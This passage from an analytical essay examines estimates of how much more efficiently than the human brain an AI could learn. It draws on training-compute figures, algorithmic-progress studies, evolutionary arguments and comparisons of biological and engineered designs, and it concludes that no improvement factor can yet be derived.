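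Their calculation starts with GPT-6, at the time a hypothetical model. They assumed that it would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, which put its training at 10^29 FLOP. If each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's, it would need

$$\frac{10^{29}}{10^{24}} = 10^5$$

times as much computation as a person's upbringing. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore save 5 orders of magnitude. They added 4 to 12 more for improvements on the brain itself, taking this range from a report that Davidson hadn't yet published. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

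Only the 4 to 12 orders of magnitude concern the improvement factor. The other 5 are how much less efficient than a brain the authors expected a machine to be. Quoting the 13 as a measure of the brain's inefficiency therefore exaggerates their central estimate by a factor of 100,000.

The August 2025 Forethought paper explains the larger part of the estimate. It lists seven ways to improve on human learning, with a low and a high guess for each.

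| Possible improvement on human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Train the brain on more data for its size | 10 | 100,000 |
| Spend more time on relevant material | 3 | 10 |
| Use better teaching material | 3 | 300 |
| Remove the brain's physical constraints | 3 | 100 |
| Extend the differences between weaker and stronger human minds | 3 | 10 |
| Find a fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 | 30 |
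| Let minds exchange information without language | 3 | 10 |
| All seven multiplied together | 7,290 | 9 × 10^13 |

The products are about 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. An earlier wording, which a reader quoted in an online discussion of the paper, gave 4 to 12, as did the February note. Davidson and Houlden thought the top of the range was extremely high and that some gains might be counted twice, so they lowered it to 10. They also assumed only 10^28 FLOP for training the machine, which reduced its expected disadvantage to 4 orders of magnitude, or 2 to 6 with the uncertainty included. Their total is 6 to 16, with a midpoint of 11, so the central estimate fell by a factor of 100 in six months.

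Two of the seven gains don't belong in an improvement factor for a single mind. Exchanging information without language would make a team more capable, but it wouldn't reduce the training each member needs. Training only on relevant material would leave out subjects such as poetry and history, which an AI researcher doesn't need for work. The resulting mind would know less than a person does, so it wouldn't be as competent. Without these two gains, the products fall to about 800 and 10^12.

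The entry for physical constraints has a clearer basis. Signals cross the brain slowly, and a synapse can adjust only in response to what happens nearby. The usual training method for artificial networks calculates how each weight contributed to the final error and adjusts it accordingly. An artificial network can also use the same weights in several places, while a brain has to learn them separately for each. These differences are real, but Davidson and Houlden say it is hard to know how much they matter, and neither 3 nor 100 follows from the list of constraints.

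The entry for differences between people depends on a rough calculation that doubling a brain's lifetime computation is equivalent to gaining about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would then be equivalent to multiplying that computation by 2^(100/30), or about 10. But an IQ score ranks a person against other people, so a score 100 points above the most intelligent person's has no settled meaning.

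### Whether the brain needs more training data

The largest entry in the table comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. If each of 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, the brain should learn from 2 × 10^15 pieces of data. Forethought counts one piece of data a second, which gives 10^9 over thirty years, or two million times too few. By the same rule, a much smaller network trained on more data could learn equally well using far less computation. Tamay Besiroglu, who ran the calculation for the paper, found a saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude.

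The result looks much less plausible when expressed as an amount of computation. A saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude reduces 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^19, enough to train a language model with about 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. People have trained many models of roughly this size, including the two Pythia models compared earlier, and none is anywhere near as capable as a person.

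The brain may learn by a better method than these models do, with only its balance between size and data being wrong. But the Chinchilla rule describes one family of artificial networks, and nobody has measured the equivalent for brains. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance for a brain could be completely different. The size of the shortage also depends on what counts as a piece of data. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and counting each one would make the shortage ten times smaller.

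Their biological argument is more convincing. Animals don't have thousands of years to learn, so a large brain that learns quickly may be worth having even if a smaller one could eventually learn as much with less computation. A machine could therefore use less computation than the brain but need more data. In the calculation above, the smaller network needs 10 billion pieces of data and the brain needs one billion.

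### How reliable the guesses are

In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a reader asked why the paper put the gain from a better learning algorithm at 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson replied that this entry stood for all other possible improvements and was "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed various people about how learning could improve on the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the paper's range, but thought the guesses were somewhat informative because the interviews might have turned up no large improvements.

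The interviews are reasonable evidence that people can think of several ways to improve on human learning. They are very weak evidence about the size of the total gain, partly because multiplying separate gains assumes that each would be just as large after all the others had been made. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on real improvements to language models. The computational savings from each change by itself multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes saved only a factor of 7.9, because the changes partly did the same job. Something similar seems likely for the brain, since better teaching material would probably help less if the learner already had a much better learning algorithm.

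A more basic problem with using 4 to 10 orders of magnitude as an improvement factor is that Davidson and Houlden were estimating how much more capable a mind could become with the same training computation. The improvement factor is how much the computation could shrink while competence stays the same. Davidson and Houlden warn that the limit on this reduction could be much closer.

A reduction of 10 orders of magnitude would cut a lifetime's 10^24 FLOP to 10^14, which a brain performs in a tenth of a second. It is hard to believe that any method could turn a newborn's abilities into an adult's with so little computation. Even a reduction of 4 orders of magnitude would leave only about 28 hours of the brain's computation. No proof rules this out, but none of the guesses in the table was about learning in a day.

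### The gap with the models of 2026

The 5 orders of magnitude in the original estimate depended on a forecast of 10^29 FLOP, which now looks far too high for most leading models. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Many of the models used considerably less.

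The comparison with a human lifetime is therefore quite different:

| Lifetime-learning compute | Gap with 10^29 FLOP | Gap with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 orders of magnitude | 4 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 | 2 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 | 0 |

For most Claude models, the right-hand column shows the largest the gap could be. If the gap is 2 orders of magnitude instead of 5, the February 2025 estimate falls from 13 orders of magnitude to 10, even if every guess about improving on the brain stays the same.

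Kaplan's figure covers only most of one company's models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI has since released models under the name GPT-6, but companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't check the forecast directly.

The gap would measure relative efficiency only if the models and people were equally competent, but they are good at different things. Genewein and colleagues list what AI systems had done by late 2026. One run proved that a version of the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time, and another found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Very few people could do either. But a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the model has to keep later experience in notes or in the text it is working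 from. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much lower on unfamiliar games when it could carry forward only its own notes. A language model also hasn't learned to use a body, which takes a child years of practice.

The gap of 2 orders of magnitude compares the training of two different sets of abilities. We can't conclude from these models that 10^26 FLOP is enough for everything a person can do, or from a person's upbringing that 10^24 FLOP is enough for everything a model knows.

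Counting training compute per running copy instead of per model can reverse the result. A company trains a model once and can then run many copies, while every person has to learn from the beginning. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that trains a model with 10^28 FLOP and has enough chips to run the equivalent of a million human researchers. That is 10^22 FLOP of training per researcher equivalent, a hundredth of what a person needs. By this measure the model is 100 times more efficient to train than a brain, although Davidson and Houlden count it as 10,000 times less efficient.

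Machines are further behind in energy. At Sharma's figure of 10^12 operations per joule, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^14 joules, or about 28 million kilowatt-hours. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over two decades, so the training run uses as much energy as about 8,000 brains do in that time. But if the company runs more than 8,000 copies of the model, each copy's share of the training energy is less than what one brain uses.

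### Whether evolution counts as training

A common objection is that a baby inherits a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model starts with random weights. If evolution counts as part of the brain's training, then 10^24 FLOP leaves out nearly all of that training.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference could be. About 100 billion people have ever been born. If each had lived for thirty years, their brains would have performed about

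$$10^{11} \times 10^{24} = 10^{35}\ \text{FLOP}$$

and earlier animals would add much more. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then look a billion times more efficient than the human brain.

The usual reply is that evolution could pass on very little of what those brains had learned. A baby inherits a genome of about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 × 10^9 bits. (Forethought uses a rounder figure of 10^9.) By Cannell's estimate, an adult's synapses store about 10^15 bits, over 150,000 times as much, and the genome also has to describe the rest of the body. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the parameters of the largest publicly available models take up about a terabyte, more than 1,000 times the size of the genome. A baby therefore can't inherit anything like a trained network. The genome has room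 for the layout of the brain, the rules by which synapses change, and some instincts, but most of what an adult knows has to come from experience.

This reply puts a limit on how much knowledge a baby inherits, but that knowledge could still have been very hard to find. A 20-digit combination for a safe contains only 67 bits, but finding it by trial and error might take 10^20 attempts. A short description of a good learning algorithm could be just as hard to find and save an enormous amount of later training.

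The fairest comparison treats evolution and AI research the same way. The code that defines a language model's structure and training method is also very short, and people found it through decades of research and many failed experiments, which developers don't include in a model's training compute. If we leave that work out, we should leave out evolution too, and compare 10^26 FLOP with 10^24. If we want to know how much compute it takes to create a mind without knowing a design in advance, we should include both searches. Evolution's total still wouldn't be a minimum, because a better search might have found the same design sooner.

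A model's training provides some of what people get from evolution and much of what they learn at school, so it doesn't closely match either. Some people compare training with evolution and the model's later use with childhood, because a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which looks more like a person's quick learning than training does. But training also gives the model detailed knowledge of chemistry, law and dozens of languages, which no genome contains.

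### How quickly training has become cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is the only part of this subject with long records. Researchers measure it by choosing a level of performance and comparing how much computation developers needed to reach it in different years. In one early study, the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years.

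Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Genewein and colleagues report that in December 2025, Ho and another group of colleagues compared newer models across many tests and found a rate of about sixfold a year. Barnett reports that published estimates range from threefold to 60-fold a year. Over five years, the lowest rate would produce a gain of about 240-fold, and the highest a gain of almost 800 million-fold.

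The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, based on models from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached each level with the least computation. Unlike the threefold estimate, it includes improvements made after a model's initial training on text. It also measures how little computation a developer needs to match a level somebody else has already reached, which may be easier than reaching it first because the later developer can copy methods or train on a stronger model's output. One online commenter on the paper thought that a yearly fall of 16 to 26 times was reasonable for the cost of reaching a given test score, but too high for algorithmic progress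 itself.

Part of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with datasets from the same period and found that the datasets made more difference. GPT-2's main source was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Newer datasets draw on the whole web, and their makers train a separate program to pick out the text that will help a model most. Patel and Han call it a "naive interpretation" to conclude that work on model design mattered much less. Still, if better data explains much of the gain, some of the saving comes from work that the count of training FLOP leaves out, such as collecting and filtering the text.

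Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that different assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also says that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that work better at larger scales.

Gundlach and colleagues found strong evidence for this. They began with an estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They then removed improvements from a small modern model to see how much computation each one had saved. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. Others from published research, such as better data, multiplied that by less than 10. The total gain at small scales was therefore less than 100 times, rather than 22,000.

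The missing gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. Before 2017, many language models used a design called an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. Most now use the transformer, which can process a whole passage at once during training. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of small sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

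If the errors of the old design shrink in proportion to *C*^(-*a*) as computation *C* increases, and those of the new design in proportion to *C*^(-*b*), the saving is

$$f(C) = k\,C^{\,1 - a/b}$$

where *k* is a constant. If *b* is larger than *a*, the saving grows with the size of the training run. With *a* equal to three quarters of *b*, for example, 10,000 times as much computation makes the saving ten times as large.

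Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical large training budget in 2023. They estimated that moving from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data by another 3.7, and all the other changes by 2.6. Together, these give a gain of about 3,400, which is closer to 22,000 but still 6.5 times too low. The largest models in the experiment had only about 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation spans several orders of magnitude and could be well off. The finding for small models doesn't depend on this extrapolation. With a budget of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the decade could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better hardware.

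The most impressive gains in training efficiency come from methods that make better use of a large amount of compute. This limits what they imply about the improvement factor, because a mind that needed far less training than a brain would, by definition, use little training compute. The gains show that developers have learned to get more out of 10^22 FLOP, but they are much weaker evidence about whether 10^22 FLOP could ever be reduced to 10^16.

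### Why a trend doesn't reveal the minimum

We can't infer from past gains how much further efficiency could improve. Suppose the computation needed to train a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP fell by a factor of six every year. After 34 years, training it would take less than one operation. The trend must therefore slow down or stop before then, but the record doesn't show whether it will stop after a further gain of a factor of 10 or a factor of 10^12.

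Sorting a list is a case where we do know the limit. A simple way to sort a million numbers is to search for the smallest, then for the smallest of the rest, and so on, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. A better method sorts small groups and repeatedly merges them, and it never needs more than about 19 million, an improvement by a factor of 26,000. We can't tell from that factor how much more improvement is possible. No method that works by comparing pairs can guarantee to finish in fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons, so less than 3 percent is left to gain.

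There is a proven lower bound on how many comparisons it takes to sort a million numbers. The numbers can be in a fixed number of possible orders, and each comparison has only two outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the orders that remain. The proof works because sorting has an exact definition. Nobody has a comparable proof for learning to do everything a person can do.

Even the measured rate of progress depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers trained with increasing amounts of computation. All of them use the same design, which splits the network into specialised parts and is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Compared with LSTMs, the series appears to become 63 percent more efficient every year, because the transformer's advantage grows with training computation. The yearly gain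 is zero when the same models are compared with ordinary transformers, since they are always more efficient by a factor of 2. A forecaster who extended the 63 percent trend could therefore go on measuring progress for years even if developers never improved on the efficiency of the design they already had.

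## Whether evolution left much room for improvement

We can't use thermodynamics or past progress in AI to work out the minimum resources a mind needs, but the brain's evolutionary history offers some clues. Many people conclude from it that much better designs must exist. Natural selection is a blind search, in which mutations arise at random and spread if they help their carriers reproduce. Human general intelligence is recent, so selection has had little time to refine it. A human brain also has to fit through a birth canal, run on the food its owner can find, and consist of living cells, which are slow. Some people are far more able than others, even though their brains are much alike. The first design to reach human-level intelligence is therefore unlikely to be the best possible.

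This is a good argument that the improvement factor exceeds one. It is much less clear that it shows the factor to be large.

### How good a blind search can be

Natural selection rarely reaches a better design when the steps towards it would first leave the organism worse off. In a giraffe, the nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and runs back up, a detour of several metres. No series of small, useful changes leads to a direct route. According to *On neuromechanical approaches for the study of biological and robotic grasp*, a review of how animals and robots control their movements, biological systems probably evolve "good-enough, sub-optimal or habitual control strategies".

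A wasteful search can still produce a very good design if it runs for long enough. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an online essay, calls evolution's use of computation "shockingly inefficient", but that describes the search rather than the design it produced. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo points out that selection acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it can find clever optimisations with almost no extra search.

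Evolution is also less likely to remove waste that uses little energy. The giraffe's detour takes only a few metres of thin fibre, whereas Scientific American reports that the human brain uses a fifth of the body's energy. A mutation that cut the brain's consumption by 5 percent without harming it would save 1 watt, or 1 percent of the body's 100 watts. That would help people who often go hungry, and much smaller advantages can spread through a population over thousands of generations. Small changes that save energy have therefore probably spread already, and the remaining savings are more likely to need a redesign.

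*Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues, 2022) found that a bird's neuron uses about a third as much energy as a mammal's. This helps birds support many neurons for their size. A macaw's 20-gram brain, for example, holds as many as a squirrel monkey's 30-gram brain. If human neurons used as little energy as birds' neurons, the human brain would need about 7 watts instead of 20. But nobody has shown that a bird's neuron does as much work as a mammal's, so the true gain in efficiency could be smaller.

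### Ancient parts and a recent ability

Yudkowsky accepts that evolution can produce nearly perfect machines. His example in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP. It may be close to 100 percent efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and an animal's whole metabolism depends on it. Neurons are younger, and he estimates that they use half a million times as much energy as the thermodynamic minimum. The brain's "software" for general intelligence is younger still, so he expects it to be inefficient too.

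Cannell replied in an online exchange that cells also handle information very efficiently. Copying one base pair of DNA, which is one letter of the genetic code and its partner, takes about 4 ATP molecules. Cannell counts this as 1 ATP per bit. Yanagida, Fujita and Iwaki (2025), in *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing*, put the energy from one ATP molecule at about 20 *kT*, so each bit takes

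$$\frac{20\,kT}{kT \ln 2} \approx 29$$

times the Landauer limit. A base pair holds only 2 bits, though, and at 2 ATP per bit the answer is 58. Cannell described the copying as within a factor of ten of the limit, which is too generous on either count. It does come out at about 1 electronvolt per bit or less, which is the minimum Cannell proposed for a fast and reliable conventional machine.

Cannell takes this as a reason to expect efficient neurons as well. He also disputes how new the human brain is, describing it as a scaled-up primate brain with a general layout that mammals have had for around 100 million years. He argues that it therefore inherited parts that selection had already refined.

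Measurements of energy use support the view that the human brain inherited its energy efficiency from its ancestors. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 percent. The human brain seems to need so much energy mainly because it has so many neurons. Energy use per synapse varies more among mammals. According to *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains*, a synapse in the cortex uses about the same energy in humans and rhesus monkeys, but up to five or six times as much in rats and cats. There is no sign that energy use per synapse fell further when human intelligence appeared.

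Great age doesn't guarantee near-perfect efficiency either. Myosin, the protein that makes muscles contract, is so old that fungi and plants have versions of it, yet muscle is only about 40 percent efficient at best. Yanagida and colleagues explain this figure with a simple model. Heat jostles part of the myosin molecule back and forth along a filament, with a new kick about every 100 microseconds, and the molecule binds firmly only after a kick that carries it far enough forward. About one kick in 3,000 (*e*^8) reaches 8 *kT*, which is 40 percent of the energy in one ATP, so each step takes about 0.3 seconds. In this model, binding only after kicks of 16 *kT* would double the efficiency to 80 percent, but each step would take about 15 minutes, which is too slow to be useful to an animal.

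Yudkowsky and Cannell could both be right. Cannell's evidence is about the energy the brain uses per operation, while the recent evolution of general intelligence is evidence about how many operations the brain's methods need. Those methods are certainly wasteful for some tasks. Written arithmetic is only a few thousand years old, so evolution has had far too little time to adapt the brain to it, which helps explain the chip's enormous lead at multiplying decimals.

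But a general intelligence also has to do things that animals have done for hundreds of millions of years, such as recognising objects. If a share *f* of the brain's energy goes on work that no design could do with less, the improvement factor for energy can't exceed

$$I \leq \frac{1}{f}$$

however much a better design saves on everything else. If *f* is one half, the factor is at most 2. Christiano's expectation that near-optimal methods take up most of the brain's resources would therefore leave very little to gain. For the factor to reach a million, almost everything the brain does, old and new, would have to be extremely wasteful.

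### Size, food and materials

Kokotajlo lists several reasons why evolution couldn't simply enlarge the brain. A brain ten times bigger would use 200 watts instead of 20, raising the body's total from 100 watts to 280, so its owner would need almost three times as much food. It would also get in the way of movement and make birth even harder. If an animal's childhood were ten times as long to give it more time to learn, it would be more likely to die before it could reproduce.

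Scarce food and a narrow birth canal would have favoured brains that did more with each watt and each cubic centimetre, which is a reason to expect the brain to be economical with both. A data centre doesn't have these limits, so engineers can build a bigger mind or train it for longer, but that takes more energy and more data. The absence of these limits is therefore a poor reason to expect a large improvement factor.

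Evolution's limited choice of materials is better evidence that the gain could be large. Evolution builds brains from proteins, fats and salty water, while engineers can also use metal, glass and silicon. Yudkowsky contrasts a neuron, which has to move thousands of ions across its membrane to send a signal at 100 metres a second, with a photon travelling down an optical fibre. Cannell replies that light takes up too much room. A photon with an energy of 1 electronvolt has a wavelength of just over a micrometre, several times the width of a synapse. Optical links are therefore a poor replacement for the dense wiring between neighbouring neurons, though they would make long connections much faster.

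### Differences between people

Two people whose brains weigh the same and use the same power can differ greatly in ability. Brain volume accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in IQ scores, so most of the variation has other causes. One likely cause is the many slightly harmful mutations that everyone carries because selection hasn't yet removed them. A brain without these mutations might work better than any that has existed, even if it were built on the same principles.

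To turn a difference in ability into an improvement factor, we need to know how much extra computation would make up for it. Forethought's rough rate was that doubling a brain's lifetime computation is worth about 30 IQ points. Someone 45 points above the average, a score that about one person in 700 reaches, would then match an average person with

$$2^{45/30} \approx 2.8$$

times the computation. So at this rate, even a very wide gap between people is worth less than a factor of three.

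The rate is little more than a guess, and it can't apply to every task. Even with a thousand times as long, an average person might never find a proof that a great mathematician finds in a week. The differences between people show that 20 watts can support much more ability than most people have, but they are weak evidence that average ability could run on far less.

### Comparing natural and engineered designs

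Evolution and engineers have solved some of the same problems, so we can compare their solutions. In *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), AI Impacts compared two animals with nine flying machines. A wandering albatross moved its own mass 2 to 8 times as efficiently as the best machine, a Boeing 747. A monarch butterfly flew at least 3,000 times as far on a given amount of energy as the best machine on that measure, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, concluded that "Evolution mostly won".

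In October 2022, AI Impacts added the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S to its comparison, which put machines 50 times ahead of the albatross in energy efficiency. The plane flew 56,000 kilometres in 26 days with 24 kilograms of batteries, which hold about 37,600 kilojoules when full. *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the distance by the battery capacity to get 1,490 metres per kilojoule, then multiplies by the plane's mass of 75 kilograms to get 112 kilogram-metres per joule.

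This counts only one battery charge for the whole flight, but the batteries recharge from sunlight every day, according to *Solar-Powered Flight and Payload*, a page from the plane's maker, AALTO. With 26 full charges instead of one, the result falls to 4.3, about twice the albatross's 2.2, and that still leaves out the solar power that runs the motors during the day. The original method also gives a higher score for staying up longer. A Zephyr flew for 67 days in 2025, and at the same distance per day on the same batteries, its score would be almost 290. The albatross's score is also inflated, because it leaves out the energy the bird takes from the wind.

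The table compares pairs of designs on several measures. The figures for flight are AI Impacts' central estimates.

| Measure | Natural design | Engineered design | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance flown per unit of energy | Monarch butterfly: 350,000 m/kJ | Boeing 747: 0.0021 m/kJ | Butterfly, by 170 million |
| Mass × distance flown per unit of energy | Monarch butterfly: 0.21 kg·m/J | Boeing 747: 0.61 kg·m/J | 747, by 3 |
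| Mass × distance flown per unit of energy | Wandering albatross: 2.2 kg·m/J | Boeing 747: 0.61 kg·m/J | Albatross, by 4 |
| Power per kilogram | Muscle: 200 W | Good hobby motor: 700 W | Motor, by 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency of muscle or motor | Mammal muscle | Motors of a walking robot | Motor, by 3 to 5 |
| Energy used to walk, for a given weight and distance | Person | Walking robot | Person, by more than 10 |
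| Share of sunlight captured | Most crops: 1 to 2% | Solar panel: about 20% | Panel, by 10 to 20 |
| Time to repay the energy used in growth or manufacture | Duckweed: about 2 days | Solar panel: about a year | Duckweed, by about 200 |

The first two rows compare the same butterfly with the same aeroplane. The butterfly goes much further on a kilojoule because it weighs about half a gram, but its lead disappears once the measure is adjusted for how much each carries. Neither measure includes speed.

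Robot parts compare much better with their biological counterparts than whole robots do with animals. The walking figures come from *Minimally Actuated Walking*, which uses Honda's Asimo as an example. If Asimo's motors are 3 to 5 times as efficient as muscle but it needs more than 10 times as much energy as a person to walk, the rest of its design must be at least 30 to 50 times as wasteful. *Ethorobotic rats for rodent behavioral research*, the source of the figures for power per kilogram, describes a similar gap. A rat running as hard as it can uses about 7 watts, while robotic rats use an average of 13.4 watts and move more slowly.

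*Why animals can outrun robots* (2024) compared the power supply, frame, actuators, sensing and control of animals and robots. With few exceptions, the engineered parts were as good as the biological ones or better. The paper concluded that animals run better because their parts work together better. It is therefore risky to judge a whole brain by its synapses, since a machine with better parts can still need more energy to do the same job.

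Terrain also matters, because wheels are efficient on prepared surfaces but do badly on rubble and soft soil, as *Terrestrial Bioinspired Robots* explains. *From cockroaches to tanks* found that animals and ground vehicles were closer to equal, with a single relation between power, mass and speed that fits both.

Whether a solar panel or a plant uses sunlight more efficiently depends on whether the comparison includes building the collector. The panel is ahead when construction is left out, and would be even if a factory turned its electricity into gas at 40 percent efficiency to match the plant, which stores energy as fuel. Counting construction favors duckweed, a small floating plant that builds more of itself very quickly. Its lead grows if we treat the panel's whole price as energy. At $1 a watt and 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, with five hours of full sun a day, the panel takes 4,000 days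 to produce electricity worth its price, while duckweed reproduces itself about 2,000 times faster.

These ratios vary too much to give a typical figure for the brain. They also can't set an upper limit on improvement, because engineers may build better machines. A solar panel shows that a design can capture far more sunlight than a crop does, but a robot that walks less efficiently than a person doesn't show that walking needs as much energy as a person uses. Where machines in the table beat biology, their lead is 20-fold or less, far smaller than the chip's lead in arithmetic.

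### Birds, planes and intricate brains

Kokotajlo uses an analogy with flight to answer the common argument that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is so intricate, mysterious and efficient. He thinks the brain would look just as it does now even if a very simple network, ten times its size and trained for ten times as long, could do everything it does. Scarce food and the dangers of a long childhood would still have favoured a smaller brain full of clever shortcuts. Much of the brain's complexity might also serve to make people care about survival and reproduction rather than to make them more capable. If the brain would look the same either way, its intricacy is almost no evidence that general intelligence needs an intricate design.

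Before the first aeroplanes, people couldn't explain how buzzards soared without flapping. Engineers then built planes that didn't flap and used far more energy than birds. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected the power-to-weight ratios of historical engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo considers this weak evidence about AI and would like to see more varied cases. Fusion power is a less encouraging case, since stars show that fusion works but decades of research haven't produced a commercial power station. Flight may also be an easier problem than general intelligence, because it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level general intelligence has evolved only once.

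Kokotajlo allows that an argument from the brain's abilities could show that machines are far off, if it showed both that an ability is necessary and that engineers won't soon reproduce it. His example is learning from little data. An AI system that learned slowly how to run a company would make expensive mistakes, and the world might change before it had learned enough. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but didn't yet accept it. He suspected that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that a flying machine would need a bird's energy efficiency.

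Kokotajlo's argument is about how hard general intelligence is to build, and is not evidence that a mind could use less compute than a brain. He imagines a network ten times the size of a brain that trains for ten times as long, so training it would take about 10^26 FLOP, 100 times the compute of a human's lifetime learning. He also assumes that evolution usually produces efficient designs, while Yudkowsky argues that biology is "simply not that efficient". The more efficient evolved designs usually are, the weaker Yudkowsky's case for a large improvement factor, so people who expect human-level AI soon because they accept Kokotajlo's reasoning have less reason to expect a large improvement factor as well.

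## The argument that no improvement factor can be derived without knowing the mechanisms

The brain's evolutionary history makes an improvement factor above one very likely, but it doesn't give the factor's size. A general argument explains why nobody has been able to derive that size, and it applies equally to energy, computation and training data:

1. The improvement factor is the amount of a resource that a brain uses, divided by the least that any system of equal competence would need.
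2. There are only two ways to learn that minimum. One is a proven lower bound that some actual method reaches. The other is an account of the task complete enough to calculate the minimum from it.
3. Nobody has either of these for general intelligence.
4. Physical limits constrain hardware, not methods. They set the least heat for erasing a bit, for example, but not the number of bits a mind has to erase.
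5. A working system shows that a certain amount of a resource is enough. It can therefore show only that the factor is at least a certain size.
6. So nobody can yet derive the size of the improvement factor.

The argument allows guessing, but it implies that every published figure for the improvement factor includes a guess about the minimum, however careful the rest of the calculation is.

A complete understanding of the brain wouldn't be enough to replace that guess. We would know how many operations the brain performs, and we might find some waste. But the minimum is the fewest operations that any possible method could use to do the same task, including methods nobody has thought of.

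### Yudkowsky's two positions

Yudkowsky is confident that the brain is far from optimal, yet he also makes one of the clearest cases against estimating how much computing power a mind needs. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he says that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at each level of knowledge. He says "we know almost nothing" about the last of these. A few lines later, he "confidently" predicts that someone with enough knowledge could match a human mind using fewer operations than a brain does, and another character in the dialogue immediately calls him a hypocrite.

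The two statements are compatible because they assume different levels of knowledge. Yudkowsky is confident that, with complete knowledge, building and running a mind would take less computation than the brain uses. He says he doesn't know how much it would take with the knowledge people have now, or with what they will have in ten years.

He illustrates the difference with a joke law, which holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even people who knew this law was true couldn't work out when the world would be in danger, because they wouldn't know today's minimum.

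Yudkowsky's claim that the brain's software is less than 1 percent efficient implies an improvement factor above 100. When he wonders how far progress could go, he also imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Such a computer performed roughly 10^8 operations a second. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, the textbook would describe an improvement of about 10 million times. Yudkowsky doesn't derive this figure, and he offers the textbook as something to keep in mind rather than as an estimate. The argument above counts against both numbers, but not against his claim that fewer operations would be enough.

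### Twenty watts, and an unknown key

Yudkowsky mainly disputes the assumption that a machine will need about as much computation as a brain. He points out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. If matching the brain's consumption were a sound way to predict when AI will arrive, it should work for watts as well as for operations.

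The argument about watts sounds absurd because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. Neurons burn glucose to pump ions, while chips switch currents with transistors. Nobody knows in the same detail how a brain uses its computation or how a future AI will. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who learned the details would find those uses just as different. He writes that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock", meaning that no improvement factor can be derived until the details are known.

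The analogy is a reason not to use the brain's power consumption as a best guess for a machine's. The brain still proves that 20 watts is enough for some general intelligence, so its consumption is an upper bound on the minimum power required. The key and the lock also aren't completely independent, because engineers took the idea of neural networks from the brain, so people may learn a little about one by studying the other.

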